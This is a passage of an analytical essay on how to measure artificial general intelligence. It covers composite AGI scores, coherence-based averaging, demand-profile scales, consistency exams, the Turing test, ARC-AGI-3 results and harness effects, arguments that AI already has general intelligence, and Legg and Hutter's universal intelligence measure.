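| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The score has better content validity than most benchmarks because it covers abilities that developers seldom advertise. The best example is storing new long-term memories, on which both models score zero. Factor analysis would have missed this shared weakness because it relies on differences between models.

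The AGI Score is not g. Hendrycks and colleagues took the list of abilities from the CHC model, but they set the weights themselves, making them equal to prioritize breadth. The total depends on that choice. If memory storage counted for 30% and the weights of the other nine abilities shrank in proportion, GPT-5 would score 44% instead of 57%. Auditory processing accounts for 6 of the 30 points that separate the two models, almost as much as reasoning. A well-educated deaf adult would lose most of the points for auditory processing, but few people would say this adult has less general intelligence.

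Reynolds calls the underlying problem commensurability. Scoring two abilities from 0 to 10 does not show that a point means the same amount of improvement on both. The score's reliability is also uncertain. *A Definition of AGI* specifies tasks for people to assess by hand, using the best evaluations available at the time, rather than a fixed set of questions. This makes it harder for developers to prepare a model for the test, but two careful testers could choose different questions and get different totals.

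Hendrycks and colleagues write that the score concerns human-level cognition and does not directly predict automation or economic effects. It is best read as a description of strengths and gaps, in which the ten separate results are more informative than their sum.

### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

An average lets an excellent result on one ability compensate for complete failure on another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a generally intelligent system needs adequate competence in every essential ability. Fourati replaces the average with the generalized mean:

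M_p = ((1/n) Σ s_i^p)^(1/p)

Here s_i is the score on ability i, n is the number of abilities, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the scores. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

A system that scores 90% on nine abilities and 0% on the tenth has an ordinary average of 81%, but its geometric mean is 0 because the product of its scores is 0. Fourati averages M_p over the range from −1 to 1 rather than choosing a single value of p. This gives the system about 32%, since M_p is 0 for every p from −1 to 0.

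By this measure GPT-5 drops from 58%, the figure Fourati uses for its ordinary average, to 24%, and GPT-4 drops from 27% to 7%. These results depend partly on how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scores zero for memory storage, so its geometric mean should be zero, but Fourati's table gives 16% because Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number to keep the formula working. Replacing them with 1% would have raised the geometric mean to about 39%, and the combined score would have risen too.

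Fourati offers two main arguments for the stricter measure. One is that it agrees better with hard reasoning tests. GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, which is closer to its 24% on the stricter measure than to its ordinary average of 58%. This is weak support, because percentages on different tests are not on a common scale. If ARC Prize had chosen easier puzzles, the ordinary average might have been the closer match.

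The other argument is that abilities depend on one another, so a severe weakness in memory or perception limits the whole system. This is often true, but if poor memory damages a system's reasoning, its reasoning score already reflects the damage, and a penalty on the total counts it again. Some severe weaknesses also leave other abilities intact. Henry Molaison, who lost almost all ability to form new lasting memories after brain surgery in 1953, still scored normally on IQ tests. The purpose of the score determines whether such a gap should lower the total slightly or reduce it to almost nothing. An employer who needs an assistant to learn a job over several months would choose a low p, while one who wants single documents translated might not care about memory.

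### Profiles in place of a total

Another approach drops the total score and predicts how a system will do on particular tasks. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, Nature, 2026) presents such a method. It starts from 18 rubrics, each describing increasing levels of one kind of demand, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science, or understanding what other people think.

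An AI model then rates each test question on every scale. In *Scales++* (2025), which reuses most of the scales, GPT-4o gives ratings from 0 to 5. The ratings for one question form its demand profile, which might be level 4 in quantitative reasoning, level 2 in reading and almost nothing else. Researchers give the same questions to the model being studied and plot how its success falls as each demand rises. The model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, and these levels form its ability profile. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0* describes the resulting battery of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks.

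The demand profiles help check content validity. If questions from a supposed reasoning benchmark mostly demand specialist knowledge, the profile shows this before anyone takes the test. Ability levels also avoid one limitation of g. According to the preprint *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), they are "not specific to any population", so adding or removing other models from the study does not change them.

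The method's main test is whether demand ratings can predict success on new questions, including questions from unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks. In *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, one of the co-authors reports that the average gap between predicted and actual success rates in the preprint was 0.022, or about two percentage points, compared with 0.075 for a rival method. The scales were only marginally better at ranking likely successes above likely failures, so their advantage lies mostly in giving realistic probabilities. This matters to someone deciding whether to use a system, because a 95% chance of success and a 75% chance may call for different decisions even if both rank as likely.

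The quality of the scales limits how good the predictions can be. The rubrics describe demands in terms meaningful to people, but models sometimes fail where people see no difficulty. The version in *Scales++*, for instance, has no scale for visual perception, so it could not explain why a model misreads a simple picture. An AI rater may also share blind spots with the models it helps to assess.

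A profile of this kind is more a substitute for general intelligence than a measure of it. The word "general" in the method's name means that the scales apply to many tasks, not that they add up to one ability. A user can learn from the profile whether a model can draft a tax letter without knowing how intelligent the model is. Deciding whether the model is AGI would still require choosing which levels suffice on which scales, with the same choices about weights and weaknesses as before. However, the method has evidence of criterion validity on new tasks, while the AGI Score is not presented as a predictor of performance on them.

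### Consistent scores and consistent systems

In testing, reliability usually means that a score is repeatable, but engineers and users often mean that a system works every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measures reliability in the engineers' sense. The exam contains 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants.

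On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly. When each had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, their average fell to 85.8%. The best result was 92.4%, which *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra. All five solved every family of questions at least once in four attempts, so their failures came from inconsistency rather than a complete lack of ability.

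The consistent scores are close to what the single-try scores imply. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, would get four answers in a row right 0.97⁴, or 89%, of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, so the exam exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general. The failures still matter in practice, because a business that runs a task thousands of times will encounter the 3% that go wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than with text.

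These models give repeatable scores even though their answers vary. A model with a 97% chance of success on each of 544 questions would score within about 1.5 percentage points of 97% on nearly every run. An average can also stay nearly the same while results on individual questions change. Reynolds cites a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Gains on some questions cancelled losses on others, so the median change in a model's overall score was under one percentage point, even though the median change on individual questions was almost seven.

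Grading is another source of error, especially with AI agents, whose work often has no single correct form. Caban surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement between graders that corrects for chance. This was not a fault in all 26, since some used a fixed rule, which leaves no second grader to disagree, and a few did no grading. But a fixed rule can be consistently wrong. Caban cites a preprint in which an automatic check for expected strings of text agreed with human graders hardly better than chance, scoring 0.049 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The human graders' agreement with each other was 0.835.

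Caban also argues that errors compound between task and score. If a test retains 70% of its validity when an AI generates the tasks, 80% when another AI plays the user and 75% when a third grades the work, multiplying these figures leaves 42%. The example usefully shows the risk of judging each stage separately, but Caban presents the formula as a heuristic, not a theorem. The three factors are different kinds of quantity, and nothing guarantees that validity can be multiplied like a fraction. Caban could not complete the calculation for any of the five benchmark set-ups examined, because none had a usable published figure for grading.

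### From a score to the next task

A valid and repeatable score still describes only the cases tested. Reynolds uses the term "projectibility" for whether evidence justifies extending a result to a particular set of untested cases. A result may be projectible to new questions of the same type but not to professional work. Testing more subjects widens coverage, but it does not automatically extend the result further. High scores in law, mathematics and coding could mean that a model is generally capable, or only that it does well on short tasks when the tester supplies all the material. To tell which, a tester has to vary the length of the tasks or withhold the material, rather than add a fourth subject in the same format.

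Some vendors of legal research tools have already made this mistake. They advertised their products as free of hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported content, because one component retrieved documents from trusted databases. They had not tested the finished answers. Magesh and colleagues tested products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that both companies' products hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

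Even two sound studies may not combine. Suppose that one study finds that models with higher benchmark scores write fewer defective legal memos, and another finds that lawyers catch 85% of defects. It is tempting to conclude that the higher-scoring model will also produce better memos after review. Reynolds shows why this may be false. Let B be the benchmark score, D the state of the draft and Z the state of the final memo. The prediction requires

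P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) P(D = d | B)

The second study supplies only P(Z | D), which doesn't account for the possibility that lawyers catch some models' errors more easily than others'. For example, two models might each write 100 drafts. The stronger model writes 10 defective drafts, mostly by leaving out important cases, and lawyers catch 5. The weaker one writes 30, mostly by inventing citations, and lawyers catch 29. Lawyers therefore catch 34 of the 40 defective drafts, or 85%. But they miss 5 from the stronger model and only 1 from the weaker, so the models' ranking reverses after review.

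A law firm can avoid the problem by testing the complete process on a sample of its own requests. The results would justify a decision about those requests, but they would not show that the model has general legal ability, let alone general intelligence. To justify a broader claim from a score, researchers would need to show that the score predicts results across many independently built systems and on tasks that the test did not include. The AGI Score's table has only two models, GPT-4 and GPT-5, which are far too few to show this and come from the same company.

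## Whether passing a test can prove general intelligence

A law firm can settle for a test on its own requests. People who say that AGI has arrived need a test that supports a much wider conclusion, and their reasoning usually has this form:

1. Only a generally intelligent system could pass test T.
2. This system passed T.
3. Therefore, this system is generally intelligent.

The argument is valid, so its conclusion is true if both premises are true. It avoids the problems of weights and averages because it requires only one test that no system could pass without general intelligence. Such a test is hard to find. A single system that passes by narrower means refutes the first premise.

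People sometimes defend that premise with a different claim, that every generally intelligent system would pass T. This claim lets us conclude only that a system that fails T isn't generally intelligent. For example, everyone who speaks fluent French can order a coffee in French, so a person who can't isn't fluent, but a tourist who isn't fluent can also order one with a phrasebook.

A more cautious defender could say that systems without general intelligence rarely pass T. Let G mean that a system is generally intelligent. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

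odds of G after the pass = odds of G before × P(pass | G) / P(pass | not G)

The original premise sets the last probability at zero, which makes G certain. Suppose instead that G seemed 20% likely before the test, that a generally intelligent system would pass 95% of the time, and that any other system would pass 10% of the time. After a pass, G is about 70% likely. If other systems would pass half the time, G is only about 32% likely. How strongly a pass supports G therefore depends heavily on how easily a system could pass without general intelligence, and this can get easier as developers learn what a test requires.

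### The Turing test and a proposed successor

Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages with them, is the best-known candidate for a test of general intelligence. Turing expected the judge's questions to range over almost any field of human activity, so a machine would need broad knowledge to pass.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the test with 126 undergraduates and 158 people from an online panel. Interrogators talked to a person and an AI system for five minutes, then had to pick the human. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to act like an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. They picked Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time when it had similar instructions. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 was picked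 only 36% of the time. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, was picked 23% of the time, slightly more than GPT-4o at 21%.

Jones and Bergen think the game tests humanlikeness and that no single test of intelligence could be decisive. They do not conclude that GPT-4.5 is generally intelligent. Their data support this interpretation. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the best clues that a witness was human. The people who competed with GPT-4.5 when it used a persona convinced interrogators that they were human only 27% of the time, but this does not suggest that they lacked general intelligence. Longer games with expert interrogators would be harder to pass but would still reward imitation.

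In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Andrew Ng proposes the Turing-AGI Test, which measures whether an AI system can do skilled work. The system gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. A judge designs a task lasting several days, such as training as a call-centre operator and then taking calls, with feedback along the way. The system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled professional.

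Because the judge keeps the task secret, developers can't tune a system to it as they can to a published benchmark. But Ng's pass condition mentions only one task, so a product built for call centres might pass if the judge happened to choose call-centre work. The first premise becomes plausible only if many judges choose very different jobs. Ng defines AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and testing for that would require at least this much variety. Ng also thinks that if every system failed, the result would usefully reduce hype about AGI.

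### How ARC-AGI-3 works

François Chollet's tests are designed to measure efficient learning rather than imitation or professional skill. He defines intelligence as the rate at which a learner turns experience and prior knowledge into new skills, on valuable tasks that involve uncertainty and adaptation. If two students reach the same standard at chess, one after 20 games and the other after 2,000, they are equally skilled, but the first learned more efficiently. The ARC Prize foundation explains that when a program has extensive built-in knowledge of a task, its success may reflect only its developer's cleverness. The foundation therefore reserves the term AGI for a system that could learn anything people can, just as efficiently.

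ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games, which the foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The first level is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned. The designers relied on ideas that people have without schooling, such as that objects persist and can collide, and avoided letters, numbers and familiar symbols. They also checked that random play would almost never solve a level after the first. Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 private and uses half of them to test commercial models and half for its prize competition.

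To measure how well people do on its games, ARC Prize invited members of the public to 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that participants received about $130, plus $5 for each game they solved, and had one attempt at each game. Usually about ten people tried a game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them completed every level, which is what it means when it says that humans can solve 100% of the games. A typical person does not solve them all. ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 attempts, or 42%, and the private games are harder.

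The score compares the number of actions an AI takes on a level, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = (h/a)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so those who gave up do not affect it. At launch it was the second-best player's count, but ARC Prize changed this in April because one lucky run could set too strict a standard. Later levels count for more, and a model gets a little extra credit for beating the baseline. The total score is the average over all games, capped at 100%.

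The score covers only part of Chollet's definition, because it counts actions within a game but leaves out the experience a model gained in training and the cost of its computation. Astra's best run on the 55 games for commercial models cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize estimates that its human participants cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

### From under 1% to 100%

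The best AI systems scored 0.26% on ARC-AGI-3 when the test came out on 25 March 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize later reported scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, and reviewed their recorded games to find out why they failed. The models often noticed what an action did without working out the rule behind it. They also mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Breakout. In one game, Opus beat the first level with a mistaken theory of what clicking did, then failed the second because it kept to that theory.

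Scores rose quickly in the summer. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 7.78% for GPT-5.6 on 9 July and 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. GPT-6 Astra came close to the maximum in September. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and GPT-6.2 Astra 100%.

ARC Prize's analysis of Astra suggests that the model had learned how the games worked. It kept notes in its own compact notation, recording positions, rules and unfinished plans. At its maximum reasoning setting, with OpenAI's own memory management method, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games.

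### Which system passed

The second premise, that this system passed the test, also needs care. ARC Prize tested Astra with two harnesses. The standard one gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to keep between moves. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's memory management features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

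| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher in OpenAI's harness with reasoning turned off than in the standard harness at maximum effort. Preserved reasoning is unlikely to explain this result, since a model with reasoning turned off should have little to preserve. How OpenAI's harness manages long conversations may matter more, but ARC Prize did not test the two features separately.

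News coverage often compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 scored in the standard harness. The Next Web also made this comparison, then corrected it in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, still a very large improvement. The list of scores over time has the same problem because it omits the harness used for each. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score was also obtained with a provider adapter.

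ARC Prize originally wanted official scores to involve no special harness. Its president, Gregory Kamradt, explained in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that whatever a company offers all its customers through its programming interface counts as part of the model, since it has to serve many purposes. Anything a user adds may contain human insight into the games. The foundation had good evidence for this concern. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% in a harness that Duke University researchers had built after studying three of the public games. In another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

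The Provider Adapter is different because it relies on general features that any developer can use. OpenAI had already complained about the standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations had tripled GPT-5.6's scores. The complaint is reasonable, since a person who forgot every thought after each move, apart from a few written notes, would probably play badly too.

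But the argument supports a conclusion only about the system that passed. Astra with OpenAI's memory features scored 99.9%, and a customer who uses the model without them gets a weaker system. The distinction matters even more with custom software. NVIDIA (2026) reported that its agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from about 30% to 100%. The company credited system design and "not model capability alone", so the result cannot show that Opus 5 is generally intelligent.

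Jones and Bergen faced a similar question about the persona that doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. They called it a distinction without a difference, since a developer could train the same behaviour into the model. The ARC-AGI-3 technical paper likewise predicts that the best general ideas from harnesses will end up inside commercial models. The model on sale will then be the system that passed, but until that happens, a claim about Astra should mention the harness.

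### Whether a system without general intelligence could pass

ARC-AGI-3 makes the first premise more plausible than the Turing test does. A player cannot look up the private games or recognize them from memory, and trying moves at random scores almost nothing. To score well, a system has to work out how each game works about as quickly as the people who finished the level.

The premise still needs qualification. ARC Prize has released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying people's moves, so a pass is informative only on games that neither the system nor its builders have seen. Narrow systems have also done surprisingly well on unseen games. Tufa Labs won a preview competition in 2025 with a small neural network that predicted which actions would change the screen. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games, far more than the leading language models managed on the full test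 months later. Tufa Labs also won the 2026 competition with 72.56%, which is higher than Astra's score in the standard harness, although on a different set of private games. Entrants build their systems for the competition, so a good result does not show that a system can do anything else.

Commercial models could also benefit from preparation, even if the test games remain secret. A developer can have a model generate and solve many similar puzzles, then train it on the solutions. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. During a test of Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning referred to colours by the numbers used in those puzzles, such as 3 for green, although the prompt didn't mention this code. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones, which makes training on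 similar games less effective but cannot rule it out.

It is hard to know in advance that only one kind of system could pass a test, and even someone who helped build the test can get this wrong. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer hired for ARC-AGI-3, told Push to Talk that he expected only a completely new paradigm to solve it, and did not think a big lab could do so with money and compute. Within months, a model from OpenAI reached 99.9%. Donkers was giving a personal opinion, and OpenAI may have done more than add compute.

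### The disclaimer and the moving goalposts

ARC Prize's post on Astra called the results a major milestone but denied that saturating its own benchmark was "proof of achieving AGI". The games are narrow in scope and format. Their rules are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and their goals are closed, so each level has a definite end. Few real problems are like this. Someone who starts a business has to decide what to aim for and deal with chance, and often never finds out whether another plan would have worked better.

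This caution predates Astra's success, which matters because a disclaimer that appeared only afterwards would look like an excuse. The foundation says it made the position clear at the launch in March, but the launch post has no such warning, and the April version of the technical paper doesn't state it outright for official scores. The paper does call the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target" that will require new versions of the test. ARC Prize may have given the warning elsewhere, such as at its launch event. The clearest early statement is from Donkers, who told Push to Talk in the spring, when the leading models still scored below 1%, "If ARC-AGI-3 gets saturated, it doesn't mean we have AGI". Chollet had also cautioned in 2024, after an OpenAI model did well on ARC-AGI-1, that the test was "not an acid test for AGI", as *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial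 Intelligence* (2025) recounts.

ARC Prize also encouraged a stronger interpretation. Its *ARC-AGI-3*, a web page from before the launch, said that "we can declare the arrival of AGI" once an artificial system matched people's learning efficiency. In April 2026 the foundation published its data on human players with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Unsurprisingly, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* described the test as an alarm. Astra then surpassed human efficiency by the foundation's own measure, but ARC Prize declined to declare that AGI had arrived.

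Critics of AI companies are often accused of moving the goalposts, which means raising the standard whenever a system meets it. Forrester makes this accusation against Gary Marcus, who helped write a definition of AGI and then shifted the debate to ten harder requirements from a bet. ARC Prize answers the accusation well by defining AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can. A system falls short of this definition if there is even one skill that people can learn and it cannot, but learning one more skill does not show that it can learn them all. ARC Prize can therefore consistently treat a low score as strong evidence against AGI and a high score as weak evidence for it.

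Under this answer, no single result would ever oblige ARC Prize to accept that AGI had arrived. Kamradt says that ARC makes a falsifiable claim that we do not have AGI, because people can solve these problems and AI cannot. Astra's result removes that reason, and the foundation has not said which future result would persuade it. It is now considering how to test for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, and for open-ended innovation. Most people could not pass a demanding test of either. If ARC Prize made such a test its standard for AGI, it would be asking for more than ordinary human ability, and the charge would be fair. It could avoid this by publishing, before the next test, a list of results that would together be enough for it to accept that AGI had arrived.

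### The case that the evidence is already sufficient

Some researchers think no decisive test is necessary. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes to the question in the title of their *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* The four come from philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. One of them, Leon Bergen, is not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the Turing tests.

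Their case is best understood as an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that would best account for the evidence as a whole. Doctors reason this way when they diagnose measles from a fever, a cough and a rash, none of which proves it alone. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have general intelligence, though to different degrees. Children and Einstein both have it, and nobody is good at everything.
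2. A fair standard for AI is therefore breadth and depth of ability comparable to an individual person's, without perfection or mastery of every skill.
3. Large language models show such ability across many fields, including some beyond language, such as suggesting which experiment to do next in biology.
4. Rival explanations keep predicting failure just beyond what models can do, and retreat after each success.
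5. General intelligence is therefore the best explanation of what the models do.

Chen and colleagues call the constant retreat "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". They also reject the objection that language models lack goals of their own, because they think a system can be intelligent without being autonomous. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes them as writing that the conclusion is "straightforward" once people make fair comparisons and avoid judging everything by human standards.

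The second premise is persuasive. Critics often require more of an AI system than any person could do, and fewer than half of human attempts at ARC-AGI-3's public games succeeded. But the premise also limits the conclusion. The philosophical essay *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues switch from "general intelligence" to "AGI". A child has general intelligence, but an AI system with a child's abilities would not be what most companies mean by AGI. The evidence could therefore justify the claim that an AI system has general intelligence without settling whether it is AGI in the companies' sense.

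Another objection is that people and language models are not comparable. Human intelligence is a natural phenomenon and the source of our concept of intelligence, while engineers built language models to predict the next piece of text. The same behaviour might have different explanations in the two cases. This is a reason for caution, but knowing how engineers trained a system does not tell us which abilities it acquired. Critics who rely on the difference still need to say what a text predictor will be unable to do.

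ARC Prize offered a rival explanation that does make such predictions. It argued in its technical paper that current models' reasoning depends on knowing enough about a subject and on training with exact feedback about which answers are right. This would explain why models excelled at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but did poorly on unfamiliar games. The results supported this explanation at first. A month after the *Nature* comment, the best models scored below 1% on games that many untrained people could finish. The standard harness may have held the models back, but a strict memory limit alone does not explain why they mistook one game for another.

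Astra's results make the case for general intelligence stronger than it was when Chen and colleagues wrote, and the rival explanation less convincing. Even in the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% on games that its developers had not seen. This score is hard to explain in ARC Prize's terms if OpenAI did not train Astra on similar games, but it is roughly what ARC Prize's explanation would predict if OpenAI trained it on large numbers of them. Kamradt says ARC Prize always asks developers whether they have trained on its tests, but its post on Astra does not report OpenAI's answer.

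## Mathematical arguments that general intelligence cannot be certified

A test covers only some kinds of problem, so it leaves room for doubt. A mathematical definition can cover every kind, and AI researchers have had one since 2007. There are also mathematical arguments that nobody could ever certify general intelligence, however good the tests. Some of these arguments are sound but rule out less than they seem to, and others depend on proofs that contain errors.

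### A score across every environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that would apply to any system, whether human, animal or machine. In *Universal Intelligence* they describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments, and turn this description into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ^π

- π is the agent, meaning any rule that chooses an action on the basis of what has happened so far.
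- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. The sum runs over every environment whose behaviour a computer could simulate.
- V_μ^π is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter include only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen "reference machine", an idealized computer that can run any program.
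- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit.

In one example, the agent repeatedly chooses "up" or "down" and gets a reward whenever its choice differs from the previous one. A short program can describe this environment, so it has a high weight. Chess takes a longer program, so it has a much lower weight.

The weights favor agents that do well in simple environments. Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 10 bits and therefore weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earned the full reward in the most complex environment and nothing elsewhere would score about 0.001, while an agent that earned half the reward in each of the two simpler ones would score about 0.19. For the same reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic program that records which actions have led to reward.

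Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter consider this preference part of intelligence, so they want agents that have it to score well on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. One good reason to doubt that appeal is that simplicity may help people judge which hypothesis is true without showing which abilities matter most. Treating patients, for example, is an important ability even though it would take a long program to describe.

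### Why the score depends on a choice of machine

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Finding K(μ) requires ruling out every shorter program, but some run for a very long time and others run forever, and no general method can tell them apart. A known program for μ therefore usually shows only that K(μ) is at most that program's length. The sum also covers infinitely many environments, each of which may never end. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that estimates can approach the true value without anyone knowing how close they are.

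An approximation might still be good enough, as it is for many quantities in science. The choice of reference machine is a deeper problem, because different machines make different programs short. Legg and Hutter point out that this hardly affects K. Any reference machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching machines changes K by no more than the length of the translator. But K is an exponent in the formula, so a 20-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

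Hutter later helped to show how serious this is. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible score by definition, as long as it uses the same reference machine as the measure. Their argument against a machine-independent score is short:

1. Look at AIXI's first action.
2. Imagine an environment in which that action leads to zero reward forever, and any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever.
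3. Choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight.
4. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

Leike and Hutter also proved that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the machine is chosen to suit it. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a given rule, but gives no further reward once the agent breaks the rule. If this environment has enough weight, breaking the rule is almost never worthwhile. They conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

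Leike and Hutter agree that their rigged machines are unnatural, but know of no satisfactory rule for restricting testers to ordinary ones. Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily other machines can imitate them, but found that the calculation does not converge. Testers could instead accept only machines with a short translator to and from a standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard. That rule might not even exclude the machine on which doing nothing is best, since doing nothing is simple behaviour and the translators can be short.

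These results concern worst cases. They do not show that scores based on ordinary programming languages would differ much in how they rank a chess program against a flexible learner. Once testers agree on a universal machine, each agent has one definite score. "Entirely subjective" is therefore too strong if it suggests that every score is worthless. But testers could not certify a score as an agent's intelligence in general, because an equally universal machine might give a very different result.

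### An attempt to build the test

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) is the most ambitious attempt to turn Υ into a practical test. It lists the original definition as "Impossible" to use as a test and changes most of its parts. The new test uses a finite sample of environments and a finite time in each. It replaces K with a computable measure of complexity that adds the logarithm of the environment's longest response time to the length of its program. This measure also penalizes environments that respond slowly.

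Their sampling also corrects a weakness in the original weights, which they estimate would give about 95% of the total weight to the 16 or so simplest environments. The score would then depend little on how an agent copes with harder ones. Many simple environments are also useless for testing because they give the same reward whatever the agent does. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore require that the agent's actions keep affecting its reward. They also let rewards range from −1 to 1 and select environments in which acting at random earns zero on average.

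The test then adapts to the agent, starting with the simplest environments and moving to more complex ones after positive rewards or simpler ones after negative rewards. The agent never plays the same environment twice, and its score is its average reward. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe call this an "anytime" test because testers can stop it at any time, though a longer test gives a more reliable score.

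The time limit starts at one microsecond and grows by half with each environment, because the tester may not know how fast the agent is. Each of the first 34 environments lasts less than a second, so a person would have little or no time to act and would score about zero. A person who then earned the maximum reward in each of the next ten would still average only 0.23 over all 44. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe want speed to count, though it affects the score less as the test gets longer. They also offer a version that counts moves instead of time, which helps testers tell a slow agent from an unintelligent one.

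They hoped that such tests would help people "grade, classify, and certify" artificial agents. *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, the web page for their anYnt project, which ended in December 2011, describes the ultimate goal as measuring apes, humans and machines in one practical way. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) tried a prototype on people and on Q-learning, a simple algorithm that learns which actions bring rewards. Q-learning performed about as well as the people, but it could not have held a conversation or planned a journey, so the prototype must have missed much of what makes people generally intelligent.

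The anytime test shows that uncomputability need not prevent testing, because testers can replace an uncomputable quantity with a computable one. But they need evidence that the replacement measures intelligence. They must still choose a reference machine, although Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect the choice to matter less in longer tests.

### AGI as a relation

A mathematical preprint from January 2026 gives up on a universal score. It treats AGI as a relation, which one can write as

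AGI(A | T, Q, f, B)

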